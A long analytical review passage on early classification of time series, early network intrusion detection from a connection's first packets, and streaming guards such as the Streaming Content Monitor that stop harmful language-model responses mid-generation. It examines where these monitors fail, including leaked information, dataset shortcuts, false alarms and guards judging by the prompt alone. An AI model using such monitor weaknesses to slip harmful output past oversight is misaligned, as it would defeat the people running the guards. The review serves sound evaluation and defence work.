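ECTS compares the prefix with similar training series, while the two EDSC methods look for short, characteristic shapes. On 150 test series, the shift reduced EDSC-KDE's correct answers from 143 to 88, when guessing between the two classes would get about 75. An ordinary classifier that waits for the complete series and then normalises it would be unaffected, because subtracting the mean removes the shift.

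The experiment shows that these algorithms are brittle, but it doesn't show how much of the original 95.3% came from information about the future. Wu and colleagues shifted only the test series, so a classifier trained on shifted series might have learned to ignore the shift. The shift is also larger than the camera comparison suggests, since each normalised series has a standard deviation of 1. The 2024 benchmark, in which normalisation hardly changed the ranking of the trigger rules, doesn't contradict this result, because its training and test data always matched.

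Wu and colleagues acknowledge that TEASER does not have the flaw. It normalises only the measurements that have arrived, and repeats this at every step. Renault and colleagues point out that the same measurements then have different values from one step to the next, which can confuse a classifier that handles prefixes of every length.

GunPoint recordings also end with padding that makes early answers look impressive. When Keogh recorded the dataset in 2003, a metronome beeped every five seconds. The actors waited about a second, took about two seconds to point a finger or aim a gun, and then rested their hand. The most informative moment, when an actor fumbles to get the gun out of the holster, comes near the beginning, and the last second or two of most recordings contain nothing useful. A method that answers halfway through may therefore only be skipping the padding. Wu and colleagues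 found similar padding in many other datasets.

### The reply

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, who developed ECONOMY, replied the same year in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful* (2021). They begin with the prefix problem. They argue that a trigger rule learns from examples, so if "cat" often turns out to be the start of "cattle", the rule will learn not to decide on that syllable alone. An animal that sees something moving in a tree faces the same choice. It would waste energy if it fled every time, but it can't wait until the leopard is fully visible.

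This is a good answer if the training data contain the cattle. GunPoint contains only two gestures, so a rule trained on it can't learn that a movement may be neither. To benefit from the argument, a developer would need long recordings of ordinary activity, in which harmless lookalikes occur about as often as they will in use. Such recordings would also help with the inclusion problem, but not with true homophones, because waiting is useless if even the complete signals look alike. Wu and colleagues concede, however, that this is a difficulty for classification in general.

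Achenchabe and colleagues also object that the comparison with words distorts the problem. The field defines early classification as labeling an entire series with a beginning and an end, and the class need not depend on one local pattern. The sentences about cats and flour therefore don't fit the definition. Some applications do, such as a trading day on a stock exchange. Wu and colleagues accept a similar case, a game controller whose user presses a button before making a gesture. For continuous monitoring, however, this definition supports Wu and colleagues' criticism, because it means the methods were not designed for the hard cases.

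The reply to the heartbeat example is that the rule should wait when delay carries almost no penalty. But half an hour can be critical for a company that has to start power plants before a peak in demand. Achenchabe and colleagues respond similarly to the objection about padding, arguing that a method should be judged by the combined penalty for errors and delay, not by the share of the series it has processed.

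Total cost is the better measure, but padding still affects it. If the cost of delay depends on the fraction of the series seen, two useless seconds at the end make every early rule look better compared with waiting, though comparisons between early rules remain fair. The costs were also still invented. Wu and colleagues had complained that the few papers with explicit costs never estimated them for a real application, and the reply contains no such estimate.

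Achenchabe and colleagues accept that normalisation leaks information about the future and that this casts doubt on some published results. They add that many methods don't need normalisation, including ECONOMY, the Stopping Rule and any other method that does not measure similarity between series. They recommend dropping the "few" normalised datasets from the benchmarks, although these make up most of the reference collection. Their argument shows that the leak is no reason to reject those methods for use on raw data. But accuracies measured on normalised data are still in doubt, because a method that doesn't need normalisation can still benefit from the leaked information.

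On the chicken example, Achenchabe and colleagues reply that a few minutes of common sense do not guarantee a good result, whereas their procedure automatically minimises a specified cost function. Most of the extra computation happens during training. They cite several applied studies and say that companies' applications are confidential or still under development. The demand for a public dataset on which early classification has proved useful therefore remains unmet.

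### Finding events without a marked start or end

The future work listed in the reply includes extensions to continuous streams and decisions that can be changed. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues, 2022) explains why streams need a new formulation. The usual trigger rules rely on a deadline T by which they must answer, but a stream has no end. It may also contain several events, and the system has to work out when each one starts and stops.

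Bondu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. In a factory, nobody needs to be told that things are normal, so delay matters only for failures. When moderating continuing discussions on a social network, a system has to classify every part as appropriate or inappropriate, and delay matters for both. The same applies to a chat service that holds text in a buffer, because it has to clear harmless text before anyone can read it.

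*When to Classify Events in Open Times Series?* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2022) adapts existing trigger rules to streams by classifying each moment separately. For example, to decide whether a machine will be in a state of failure at noon on Wednesday, the system in their experiment can answer as early as 10 a.m. on Monday, 50 hours ahead, and must answer by 10 p.m. on Wednesday, ten hours afterwards. Every hour, it looks at the latest ten hours of measurements and decides whether to answer or wait, using a separate classifier for each distance between the present and the target hour. The system does this for each hour in the stream, and neighbouring hours with the same answer can then be joined into an event.

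The trigger rules need only small changes. The Stopping Rule, for instance, used the fraction of the series seen, t/T. The new version replaces it with

(η_M − η) / (η_M − η_m),

where η is the number of hours until the target, η_M is the earliest point at which the system may answer (50) and η_m is the latest (−10). The value rises from 0 to 1 as time runs out, and is 0.83 at the target itself. ECONOMY estimates its expected costs for each remaining distance to the target.

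Achenchabe and colleagues tested both adapted rules, ECONOMY and the Stopping Rule, on a year of hourly data from 100 factory machines, with 761 failures in 876,100 timestamps, or about one in 1,150. The penalty for a missed failure was 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay also varied widely. When the delay penalty was low, both rules had significantly lower total penalties than a confidence threshold, which mostly switched between answering at once and waiting until the last moment. When the delay penalty was high, answering immediately was best, and both rules did as well as a baseline that always did so. But the classifiers were no better than chance at 50 hours, so the best policy in those cases was to decide without useful evidence.

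The method makes progress on the objection about marked starts and ends, since it needs neither when it is running. It addresses false alarms less well, because Achenchabe and colleagues report average costs and decision times but not the number of false alarms per failure, the figure that worried Wu and colleagues. If a missed failure costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, a rule can raise hundreds of false alarms for each failure it catches and still have a low average cost.

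The method also assumes that the warning signs of a failure stay the same over the years. In one test from *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues suddenly moved the informative pattern to the last quarter of their artificial series. A system that retrained its classifier but not its trigger rule had a total penalty about a third higher than one that retrained both, and its results varied widely between runs. The series were all 100 measurements long, so how well trigger rules work when an open stream changes remains largely untested.

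### Changing a decision at a price

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification*, allowed a classifier to change its earlier decisions. They imagine a self-driving car travelling at 120 km/h. Its camera detects a dark shape 300 metres ahead, with a 0.8% probability that it is an obstacle. Braking is reasonable if a collision would be more than 125 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. At 100 metres the radar comes into range and finds nothing, because the shape is a dark patch on the road, so the car releases the brake.

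In this version of the problem, the total cost for one series is

cost = C_m(ŷ_last | y) + C_d(t_last) + the sum of C_cd over all changes,

where ŷ_last is the final answer, t_last is the time of the last decision, and C_cd is the cost of changing from one answer to another. Bondu and colleagues trace the cost of a change to work already done for the wrong answer that is of no use for the new one.

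The adapted version of ECONOMY changes its answer only if the classifier now favours a different class, no later time is expected to be better for the change, and the expected reduction in the error penalty exceeds the added penalties for delay and for the change itself. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.05 for a change, and 0.025 for a delay lasting the full series. Answering at 20% of the series and changing the answer at 60% adds 0.01 for delay and 0.05 for the change. With two classes, the change is worthwhile if the new answer is more than 53% likely to be right, because its probability then exceeds the old answer's by more than 0.06. If the penalty for a change were 0.5, the new answer would have to be more than 75.5% likely to be right.

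Achenchabe and colleagues also prove that a single, well-timed decision is always best when changes are penalized. With hindsight, a system could skip its earlier answers and avoid the penalty for changing them. Revoking an answer is useful only because the system doesn't know in advance which answers will be wrong.

They compared the irrevocable ECONOMY with two revocable versions on 34 datasets, allowing a change after every 5% of the series. Only 3% of ECONOMY's first decisions could usefully be revoked when the delay cost was low, and 8% when it was medium. Both revocable versions still had significantly lower costs than the irrevocable one over a wide range of settings. In almost a third of the settings, the version that took the cost of changing a decision into account did significantly better than the one that ignored it. Neither beat the irrevocable version when a change cost more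 than about 0.1, a tenth of the cost of an error.

That limit fits the original objection. A car can release its brake after a second or two with little harm, but staff who have cleared a building can't get the lost time back, and they will be slower to leave at the next alarm. The experiment doesn't show which applications can reverse a decision easily, because Achenchabe and colleagues chose the penalties themselves. Revocation also requires data to keep arriving after the first decision. A chat service could hide a suspicious response while the model finishes it, and restore the text if it proves harmless. If the service stops the model instead, no later text can show that the alarm was false.

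## Detecting network attacks from the first packets of a connection

Companies monitor their networks for attacks, but an attack can do its damage before a slow detector has finished analysing the connection. Early intrusion detection means trying to recognise an attack from the connection's first packets. Unlike a heartbeat or a microwave oven, an attacker may try to avoid recognition.

Computers send data in small blocks called packets. Each packet has headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, and usually a payload, which is the content. A flow is the series of packets that make up one exchange between two programs. Detectors usually assign packets to the same flow if they share five values: the two addresses, the two ports (numbers that direct data to a particular program, such as 80 for a web server) and the protocol. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic,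 the two computers exchange three short packets to set up the connection before the client sends its request.

Many machine-learning detectors classify a flow from statistics such as its total number of packets and their average length. These statistics are final only when the flow ends, which happens when one side closes the connection or no packet arrives for a set time, such as 120 seconds. *A Flow is a Stream of Packets* (Giryes, Shafir and Wool, 2024) reports that complete flows in CICIDS2017, the field's best-known dataset, lasted about 19 seconds on average. By then, an intruder may have already sent a malicious command and received the response.

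### A verdict after one to three packets

*Early Detection of Network Attacks Using Deep Learning* (Ahmad, Truscan and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that reads the raw bytes of each packet. It discards the headers that contain network addresses, so it cannot learn to recognise particular machines, and keeps about 450 bytes of the rest. A small neural network processes the packets, averages the results over the flow, and gives a probability for ordinary traffic and for each of three kinds of attack on websites: brute force (trying a list of passwords), cross-site scripting (planting a script in a web page) and SQL injection (slipping database commands into a request). The training data included flows cut off at every tenth of their length.

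The trigger rule is a confidence threshold that the network's administrator sets. The detector checks it after every packet and returns "unknown" until its confidence in a class exceeds the threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the detector on one day of CICIDS2017, with 27,129 ordinary flows and 2,180 attacks. When given complete flows, the detector correctly classified 94.4% of the ordinary flows, 82.8% of the brute-force attacks, 91.1% of the cross-site scripting attacks and 52.8% of the SQL injections. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these four figures, was 80.3%. The SQL injection figure is very uncertain because each test set contained only six examples.

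They measured earliness as

earliness = (T − t) / (T − 1),

where T is the number of packets in the flow and t is the smallest number from which the detector predicts the right class. A value of 1 means that the first packet was enough. On average, t was 1.00 for cross-site scripting, 1.17 for brute force, 2.11 for ordinary traffic and 2.80 for SQL injection. Each packet took 0.04 milliseconds to process on a fast graphics card, while the relevant packets arrived about 16 milliseconds apart, so the detector easily kept up.

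The values of t are less impressive than they look, because they cover only correctly classified flows and count packets up to the first correct prediction. A live system has no way to determine which of its predictions is correct. A program that guessed one of the four classes at random after every packet of a long flow would need only four packets on average to guess correctly. A user needs to know how often the detector's final decisions are correct when made after one to three packets, but the reported 80.3% applies to complete flows.

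The result for cross-site scripting is also odd, because the first packet of a TCP connection normally carries no web request and so cannot contain the malicious script. If one packet is enough, the detector is probably using something else about these flows, perhaps a value in the remaining header, which includes the port numbers.

### Floods as sets of packets

Giryes and colleagues designed their detector for denial-of-service floods, in which many machines send a service so much traffic that it can no longer respond to its users. The detector uses 15 values from the headers of each packet, including its length, its direction and the time since the previous packet, but not the payload. The inputs exclude addresses and absolute times, which made the models overfit, and include port numbers only up to 1023, which belong to well-known services.

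An ordinary decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about a fixed list of numbers, so it cannot handle a varying number of packets. Giryes and colleagues use a Set-Tree, whose questions concern a whole set of packets F:

|F|^(−β) × Σ_{p∈F} (p_j)^α ≥ θ,

where p_j is the value of feature j for packet p, and θ is a threshold learned in training. With α = 1, the left side is the sum of the values if β = 0 and their mean if β = 1. Each question also picks out the packets that contributed most to the result, and later questions can look at those packets alone. The tree can therefore check, for example, whether a flow contains at least five outgoing packets longer than 70 bytes.

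Giryes and colleagues trained the model on complete flows and tested it at fixed cut-offs, with no adaptive trigger rule. The test sets were half attacks and half ordinary traffic. On CICDDoS2019, a dataset of floods, accuracy was 99.975% after two packets and 99.980% on complete flows. The first two packets took 10 milliseconds on average, 99.8% less than the 4.9 seconds for complete flows.

But in eight of the eleven kinds of flood, the median flow had only two packets, so for at least half of those flows the early decision used the whole flow. Floods that misuse the protocol for setting computers' clocks are a fairer test because their median flow had 40 packets, and accuracy after two packets was still 99.9%. But those flows last only 15 milliseconds on average, and a flood consists of a great many of them, so cutting one short achieves little unless the system also uses the alarm to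 block the others.

CICIDS2017 contains longer attacks, and on that dataset accuracy depended much more on waiting:

| Kind of attack | Median packets | Accuracy after 2 | After 4 | After 14 | Complete flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 2 | 94.6% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Distributed flood | 8 | 45.7% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Guessing FTP passwords | 12 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
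| Guessing SSH passwords | 26 | 78.4% | 79.3% | 92.7% | 98.9% |
| Whole test set | 4 | 81.0% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

After two packets, the model did worse than a coin toss on distributed floods. This may be partly because its most important feature on this dataset was a flag that marks the abrupt end of a connection, which usually comes late. SSH password guessing had the longest flows, so detecting it early would save the most packets, but it was among the hardest attacks to recognise from the first four packets.

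Even a few packets can take a long time to arrive. The first four took 4.8 seconds on average, a quarter of the duration of a complete flow. For GoldenEye, a denial-of-service tool, the first two took 11.9 seconds of a 19.4-second flow.

### Arrival times in A-THENA

*A-THENA* (Panopoulos, Bartsioka and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack detector for internet-connected household and industrial devices. It uses each packet's arrival time and 448 of its raw bytes, excluding the network addresses. The detector is a tiny transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with about 5,000 parameters.

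A transformer needs a positional encoding, a set of numbers that indicates where each item stands in the sequence. The standard version calculates these from the item's position, pos:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)) and PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d)),

where d is the number of values in the encoding. A-THENA replaces pos with the time since the first packet. Under the standard version, a password-guessing program that sends a packet every 0.01 seconds gets the same encodings as a user whose packets are two seconds apart. With arrival times, the encodings differ. Panopoulos and colleagues trained versions with three such encodings and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They also weighted each training example by e^(−0.1n), where n is its number of packets, so an error on a one-packet flow counted 18 times as much as an error on a 30-packet flow.

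A-THENA's confidence threshold is 95%, and it decides after 30 packets if no class has reached that level. On IoTID20, the hardest of three datasets, thresholds of 60% or less gave decisions within 15 packets but an accuracy of only about 89%. Panopoulos and colleagues apparently compared thresholds on the test flows themselves, which may have flattered the final results slightly:

| Dataset | Test flows | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Attacks missed | Slowest correct decision |
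|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIoT23-WEB (web attacks) | 226 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 packet |
| MQTT-IoT-IDS2020 (scans, password guessing) | 2,263 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 packet |
| IoTID20 (floods, scans and others) | 1,962 | 93.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 30 packets |

This measures earliness better than the 2022 metric because it counts the packets until the trigger rule makes its decision. But reporting only the slowest correct decision hides the typical delay on IoTID20.

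Panopoulos and colleagues also retested the eGlo detector, which they credit in their results tables to the 2022 paper by Ahmad and colleagues. It needed at most three packets for each correct decision, but it raised false alarms on 29% of the ordinary flows in CICIoT23-WEB and 33% of those in MQTT-IoT-IDS2020. It raised no false alarms on IoTID20, where its accuracy was 82%.

A-THENA scored perfectly after one packet, even though the first arrival time is always zero and so carries no information. Panopoulos and colleagues argue that timing helped during training, when the model learned better representations of the opening packets from longer flows. The best versions without arrival times reached 88.9% and 95.0% on the same two datasets, so training with arrival times does seem to have helped. But this does not explain how the first packet of a password-guessing attack differs from that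 of an ordinary login, since the attack consists of many attempts and one packet cannot show repetition.

### What the datasets give away

Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, examined studies that had reported near-perfect detection from single packets. They think many of these models relied on features of the particular recording rather than features of the attack. If one machine launched all the attacks, a model can detect them by its address. Port and sequence numbers likewise identify packets from the same session, so if a random split puts some of those packets in the training set and others in the test set, a model can label the test packets by matching them to the training packets. One result they consider suspect is 99.98% accuracy on MQTT-IoT-IDS2020, a dataset on which A-THENA scored 100%.

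Even a simple feature such as packet size can be misleading. Kostas and colleagues trained a decision tree on packet size alone, using one session of a flood attack. It classified every packet correctly in a second session, where the attacker had used packets of the same size, but its accuracy fell to 3.2% in a third session, where the size was different. In a recording of a different attack, all the packets before a certain moment were harmless and all the later ones were malicious, so the timestamp alone was enough for 99.7% accuracy.

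Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, tested a classifier trained on the CICIDS2017 dataset to detect attacks including Heartbleed, which tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. They extracted a simple decision tree that reproduced the classifier's decisions. It showed that the classifier recognised Heartbleed by the length of the server's largest packet, and two password-guessing attacks probably by their port numbers. In the original recording, the attacker never closed the connection between Heartbleed messages, so these connections also had unusually long total gaps between packets. The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection after the server had leaked data. The classifier had an F1 score of 100% on the original attacks but recognised none of the new ones.

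Removing addresses does not remove every shortcut. In another test by Jacobs and colleagues, a neural network read raw bytes to classify connections by whether they used a virtual private network. Most files in one class lacked a header that the other class had, so the same byte position held different information in each class. Altering the three most informative bytes made no difference, because the neural network found other shortcuts. Its F1 score fell from 96% to 40% only when the researchers randomised the first 128 bytes. The early detectors of 2022 and 2026 also read raw bytes, so leaving out addresses is a sensible precaution but does not prove that they have learned to recognise attacks.

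The problem goes back at least to a well-known dataset from 1999, in which attacks had values in one header field that never occurred in the background traffic (Garcia C. et al., 2019, *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection*). The problem also affects the related task of classifying encrypted traffic. *SoK* (2026) found that a rule using only the destination address reached a balanced accuracy of 62% on one dataset, where chance was 0.3%.

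CICIDS2017 also has plainer faults. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and wrongly assembled flows. According to *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023), the dataset's external attack traffic came from just four addresses. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release and also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, which left only 104 web attacks. Ahmad and colleagues had used 2,180 from the original release. The two counts come from traffic processed in different ways, but they suggest that many of the test attacks Ahmad and colleagues used in 2022 were near-copies of training attacks.

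*Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) found, however, that a random forest, a standard classifier, scored highly on both the original and the repaired versions of CICIDS2017. Errors in assembling and labelling the flows are therefore not the only reason for the high scores. But the repaired versions come from the same recorded week, so they contain the same attackers' machines and habits. Panopoulos and colleagues addressed the suspicion of overfitting or leakage with cross-validation, training and testing on different parts of each dataset in turn. Accuracy on their two easiest datasets stayed at 99.9% and 100%. A lucky split is therefore unlikely to explain these scores, but all parts of a dataset share the peculiarities of the same recording.

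A stronger test would be to train a detector on one network and use it on another. None of the three early detectors has passed such a test, because their developers always trained and tested them within a single dataset. The most encouraging evidence from a real network comes from *FastFlow* (2025), which describes a system that classified traffic on a large campus network from about ten packets, in less than one or two seconds. However, the system identified applications and content providers, which is easier than detecting attacks because application developers and content providers have little reason to disguise their traffic.

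### When one flow in 10,000 is an attack

Test sets for intrusion detection contain far more attacks than most real traffic does. The security researcher Stefan Axelsson is known for pointing out what this does to a detector's alarms. Suppose one flow in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million flows:

| | Attacks | Ordinary flows |
|---|---|---|
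| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Raising recall to 100% would add just one real alarm.

The published detectors fall far short of this. After four packets of a CICIDS2017 flow, the detector by Giryes and colleagues had a recall of 94.2% and a precision of 99.3% on a test set that was half attacks. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 0.7%, so if one flow in 10,000 were an attack, precision would fall to 1.4%. The 2022 detector misclassified 5.6% of ordinary flows even when given the complete flows. If attacks were equally rare, it would raise about 560 false alarms for every attack in the traffic.

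A-THENA raised no false alarms in its tests, but the tests were too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low enough. With no false alarms among the 602 ordinary test flows from MQTT-IoT-IDS2020, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% (at 95% confidence), and at that rate only about 2% of alarms would be real. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 ordinary flows with no false alarms.

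The calculation treats every flow separately, which is too pessimistic for some attacks. A scan or a flood produces thousands of flows, so a system can ignore many isolated false alarms by waiting for several alarms about the same source or target. But waiting for more than one flow uses up some of the time that early detection saved.

### When the attacker controls the opening

An attacker can influence the contents and timing of the first packets, as long as the connection still works and the attack still has its effect. An early detector is more vulnerable to this than one that sees the complete flow, because it has less other evidence to use.

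The Heartbleed experiment by Jacobs and colleagues shows that one small change in behaviour can defeat a classifier, even one that uses statistics of the complete flow. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) tested waiting times from 1 to 330 seconds on the successor to CICIDS2017. Its detector came close to its best F1 within ten seconds and gained less than 1% by waiting longer. The paper still recommends 50 seconds because shorter waits leave the detector more vulnerable to floods that arrive slowly.

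Panopoulos and colleagues randomly shifted arrival times, dropped packets and inserted empty ones while training A-THENA, which should help it cope with an unreliable network. They have not tested it against attackers who deliberately manipulate the timing. Even good results on such a test would show only that a detector resists altered versions of known attacks, not that it can recognise new kinds. The title of *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* makes the same distinction.

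## The Streaming Content Monitor: training on token labels

Guards trained on full responses lose accuracy when they judge prefixes, just as detectors trained on complete network flows do when they judge the first few packets. Some developers run such a guard repeatedly as a response grows, treating each prefix as a finished answer. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy and built a guard, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), to avoid it. They trained it on FineHarm, a new dataset in which every word of a response has its own label.

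### A full-response guard on prefixes

Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and the smaller ModernBERT to classify complete responses as harmful or safe. They then tested each model on complete responses and, separately, prefix by prefix. Their main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe responses.

| Guard | Macro F1, complete responses | Macro F1, prefixes | False alarm rate, complete responses | False alarm rate, prefixes |
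|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.44 | 93.21 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 6.7% | 36.8% |

The main problem for the larger models was false alarms, although Li and colleagues had expected the mismatch between training and use to make guards stop harmful responses late. The 7B guard caught more harmful responses on prefixes than on complete text (98.4% against 92.3%), but it also stopped more than a third of the safe responses.

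Performance drops most on safe responses because each extra check can raise a false alarm, whereas extra checks on a harmful response give the guard more chances to catch it. The guard also learned from finished answers, where a refusal is obvious, but after two or three tokens almost all of its evidence is the prompt. In FineHarm, 37% of the safe responses are replies to harmful prompts.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Li and colleagues used the best of several stopping rules for each guard, and all but the 0.5B guard did best with the strictest one, so an even stricter rule might have prevented more false alarms. The 7B guard was also the weakest of the four on complete responses, so it is a poor example of what a large full-response guard can do.

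### Labelling 29,000 responses

Most of FineHarm comes from WildGuard, whose responses were written by nine models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. To get more harmful examples, Li and colleagues had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 answer further prompts, and used a majority vote of three automated moderation tools to label the results. They then labelled the words in three steps:

1. A language model split each response into sentences and marked each sentence as harmful or safe.
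2. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and a safe response only if all its sentences were safe.
3. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. Every other word counted as safe.

One response in the dataset contains some sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean and then an explanation of how to break into somebody's email. A single label for the whole response would mark the poem as harmful, whereas the word labels mark only the part about hacking.

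The labels also require SCM to learn to guess from context how a sentence will end. In "Here are the detailed steps on how to physically harm a public figure", the word "steps" is labeled harmful, although the words up to that point could introduce a recipe.

The final dataset has 12,837 harmful and 16,245 safe responses. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labeled harmful.

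How Li and colleagues assembled the data probably makes the task easier than real moderation. They started with 29,564 safe responses, but 45% of these are missing from the final dataset, compared with 9% of the harmful ones. The only removal step they describe is the check for consistent labels. They told the labelling model to mark sentences that were "harmful or sensitive", so the check would have removed many safe responses that discuss a sensitive subject acceptably. A guard is especially likely to stop such responses by mistake.

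The uncensored model also contributed only harmful responses, and these made up about 5,700, or 41%, of the harmful responses collected. A guard could learn to recognise that model's style instead of the harm, much as an attack detector can learn to recognise the attacker's address instead of the attack.

Ant Group's Sing Team, which built a competing benchmark, inspected the word labels by hand and reports finding "substantial noise" in them (*SingProbe Technical Report*, 2026). The team argues that harm usually comes from how words combine, so a single word often has no stable label.

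### A loss with three parts

SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with two small classifiers in place of its usual output. The token scorer gives every token a score between 0 and 1 for harm. The holistic scorer gives one score, c_hol, to the whole response, using the model's internal representation of the last token. Training minimises

L = α L_tok + (1 − α) L_hol + β L_logic,

where α and β are weights. L_tok penalises token scores that disagree with the word labels, and L_hol does the same for the holistic score and the response's label. L_logic penalises contradictions between the two scorers. If c_max is the highest token score in the response, then

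L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol × (1 − c_max)).

If the holistic scorer gives a response 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is −log(0.28), or 1.27. If one token's score rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. In the opposite case, with a holistic score of 0.1 and a token at 0.9, the penalty is only 0.01. Li and colleagues describe the rule as working in both directions, so that a safe response should contain no harmful tokens, but the formula only enforces that a harmful response should contain at least one. Only L_tok directly discourages harmful scores in safe responses.

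The logic term should therefore mainly help SCM catch more harmful responses. When Li and colleagues removed it, recall fell by about five or six points at every model size. The false alarm rate also fell for the 0.5B and 7B versions, as expected, but rose from 2.1% to 6.5% for the 1.5B version.

Performance was relatively poor with α at 0, which removes the word labels from training, and improved markedly with α between 0.2 and 0.6. Removing the holistic loss reduced the 7B version's macro F1 from 97.45 to 90.78. Li and colleagues use the holistic scorer only during training, to shape the network that both scorers share so that the token scores reflect where a response is heading.

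### Stopping after k harmful tokens

SCM flags a token if its score reaches a threshold θ, and stops the response once it has flagged k tokens in total. In symbols, it stops at the first token i for which

Σ_{j≤i} 1[c_j ≥ θ] ≥ k,

where c_j is the score of token j and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After tuning, k was 4 for all three sizes and θ was 0.6 or 0.7.

The flagged tokens don't have to be consecutive, unlike the agreeing predictions that TEASER requires. This suits the labels, because harmful sentences also contain words like "the" and "of" that SCM has learned to score as safe. But the count never resets, so scattered false flags add up. If each token of a safe response had an independent 0.2% chance of a false flag, a rule with k = 4 would stop about 2% of responses with 500 tokens but 57% of those with 2,000. These figures are only illustrative, because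 real flags come in runs. FineHarm is a weak test of this problem because its safe responses average only 216 words.

Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. Given the mix of responses in FineHarm, this implies that the false alarm rate fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. Li and colleagues suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where interruptions are a bigger problem than occasional misses.

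### Accuracy and speed on FineHarm

With these settings, SCM came close to or exceeded the accuracy of full-response guards that had read everything:

| Size | SCM, macro F1 on prefixes | Full-response guard, macro F1 on complete responses | SCM, recall | SCM, false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95.64 | 95.74 | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| 1.5B | 97.91 | 98.19 | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| 7B | 97.45 | 92.75 | 97.2% | 2.3% |

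The 7B version's lead over its full-response counterpart reflects the weakness of that counterpart more than any benefit of streaming. The 1.5B version was the most accurate on this data, so a service would have had no reason to use the larger one. The 7B version's false alarm rate of 2.3% is also high for ordinary traffic. If one response in a thousand were harmful, it would raise about 23 false alarms for every correct one.

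SCM detected about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it had processed 18% of a response before flagging it. Harmful responses in FineHarm average 416 words, so 18% is about 75 words. In a latency test, the monitor was slightly faster than a generator of the same size, so it should stay only one token behind.

The word labels account for only part of this result. Li and colleagues also trained the 1.5B version on cruder labels, made by copying the response's label to every token. This marks even the harmless opening of a harmful response as harmful, yet macro F1 still reached 95.38. The full-response guard of the same size scored 87.79 on prefixes, so about three quarters of SCM's improvement did not depend on knowing which words were harmful. Two more elaborate labelling methods did worse than copying. One marked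 the words to which an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart assigned very different probabilities (89.92), and the other marked the words that GPT-4o-mini deleted to make a response harmless (92.76).

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained their detector with one label per response and no word labels. The detector learns to score the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten according to the response's label, with a penalty whenever the harm score drops during the response. In use, a single flagged token is enough to stop a response.

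### How much the prompt gives away

The composition of FineHarm suggests a simple test of the claim that SCM detects harm early. Li and colleagues report how many responses of each kind answer a harmful prompt:

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 12,677 | 160 |
| Safe response | 6,091 | 10,154 |

A rule that gives each response the same label as its prompt, harmful or harmless, would be right for 12,677 + 10,154 = 22,831 of the 29,082 responses, or 78.5%. It would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses before the model had written a word. Stopping early on a dataset like this therefore doesn't prove that a guard has recognised anything harmful in the response.

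The rule's results are strikingly similar to those of the full-response guard that did so badly on prefixes:

| | Recall | False alarm rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the prompt | 98.8% | 37.5% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on prefixes | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6 |
| SCM-7B | 97.2% | 2.3% | 97.5 |

The first row covers the whole dataset, while the other two cover only the test split, which is about a tenth of it. Matching totals also don't prove that the same responses were stopped. But the most likely explanation is that the 7B guard usually based its decision on the prompt, and so stopped most refusals of harmful requests.

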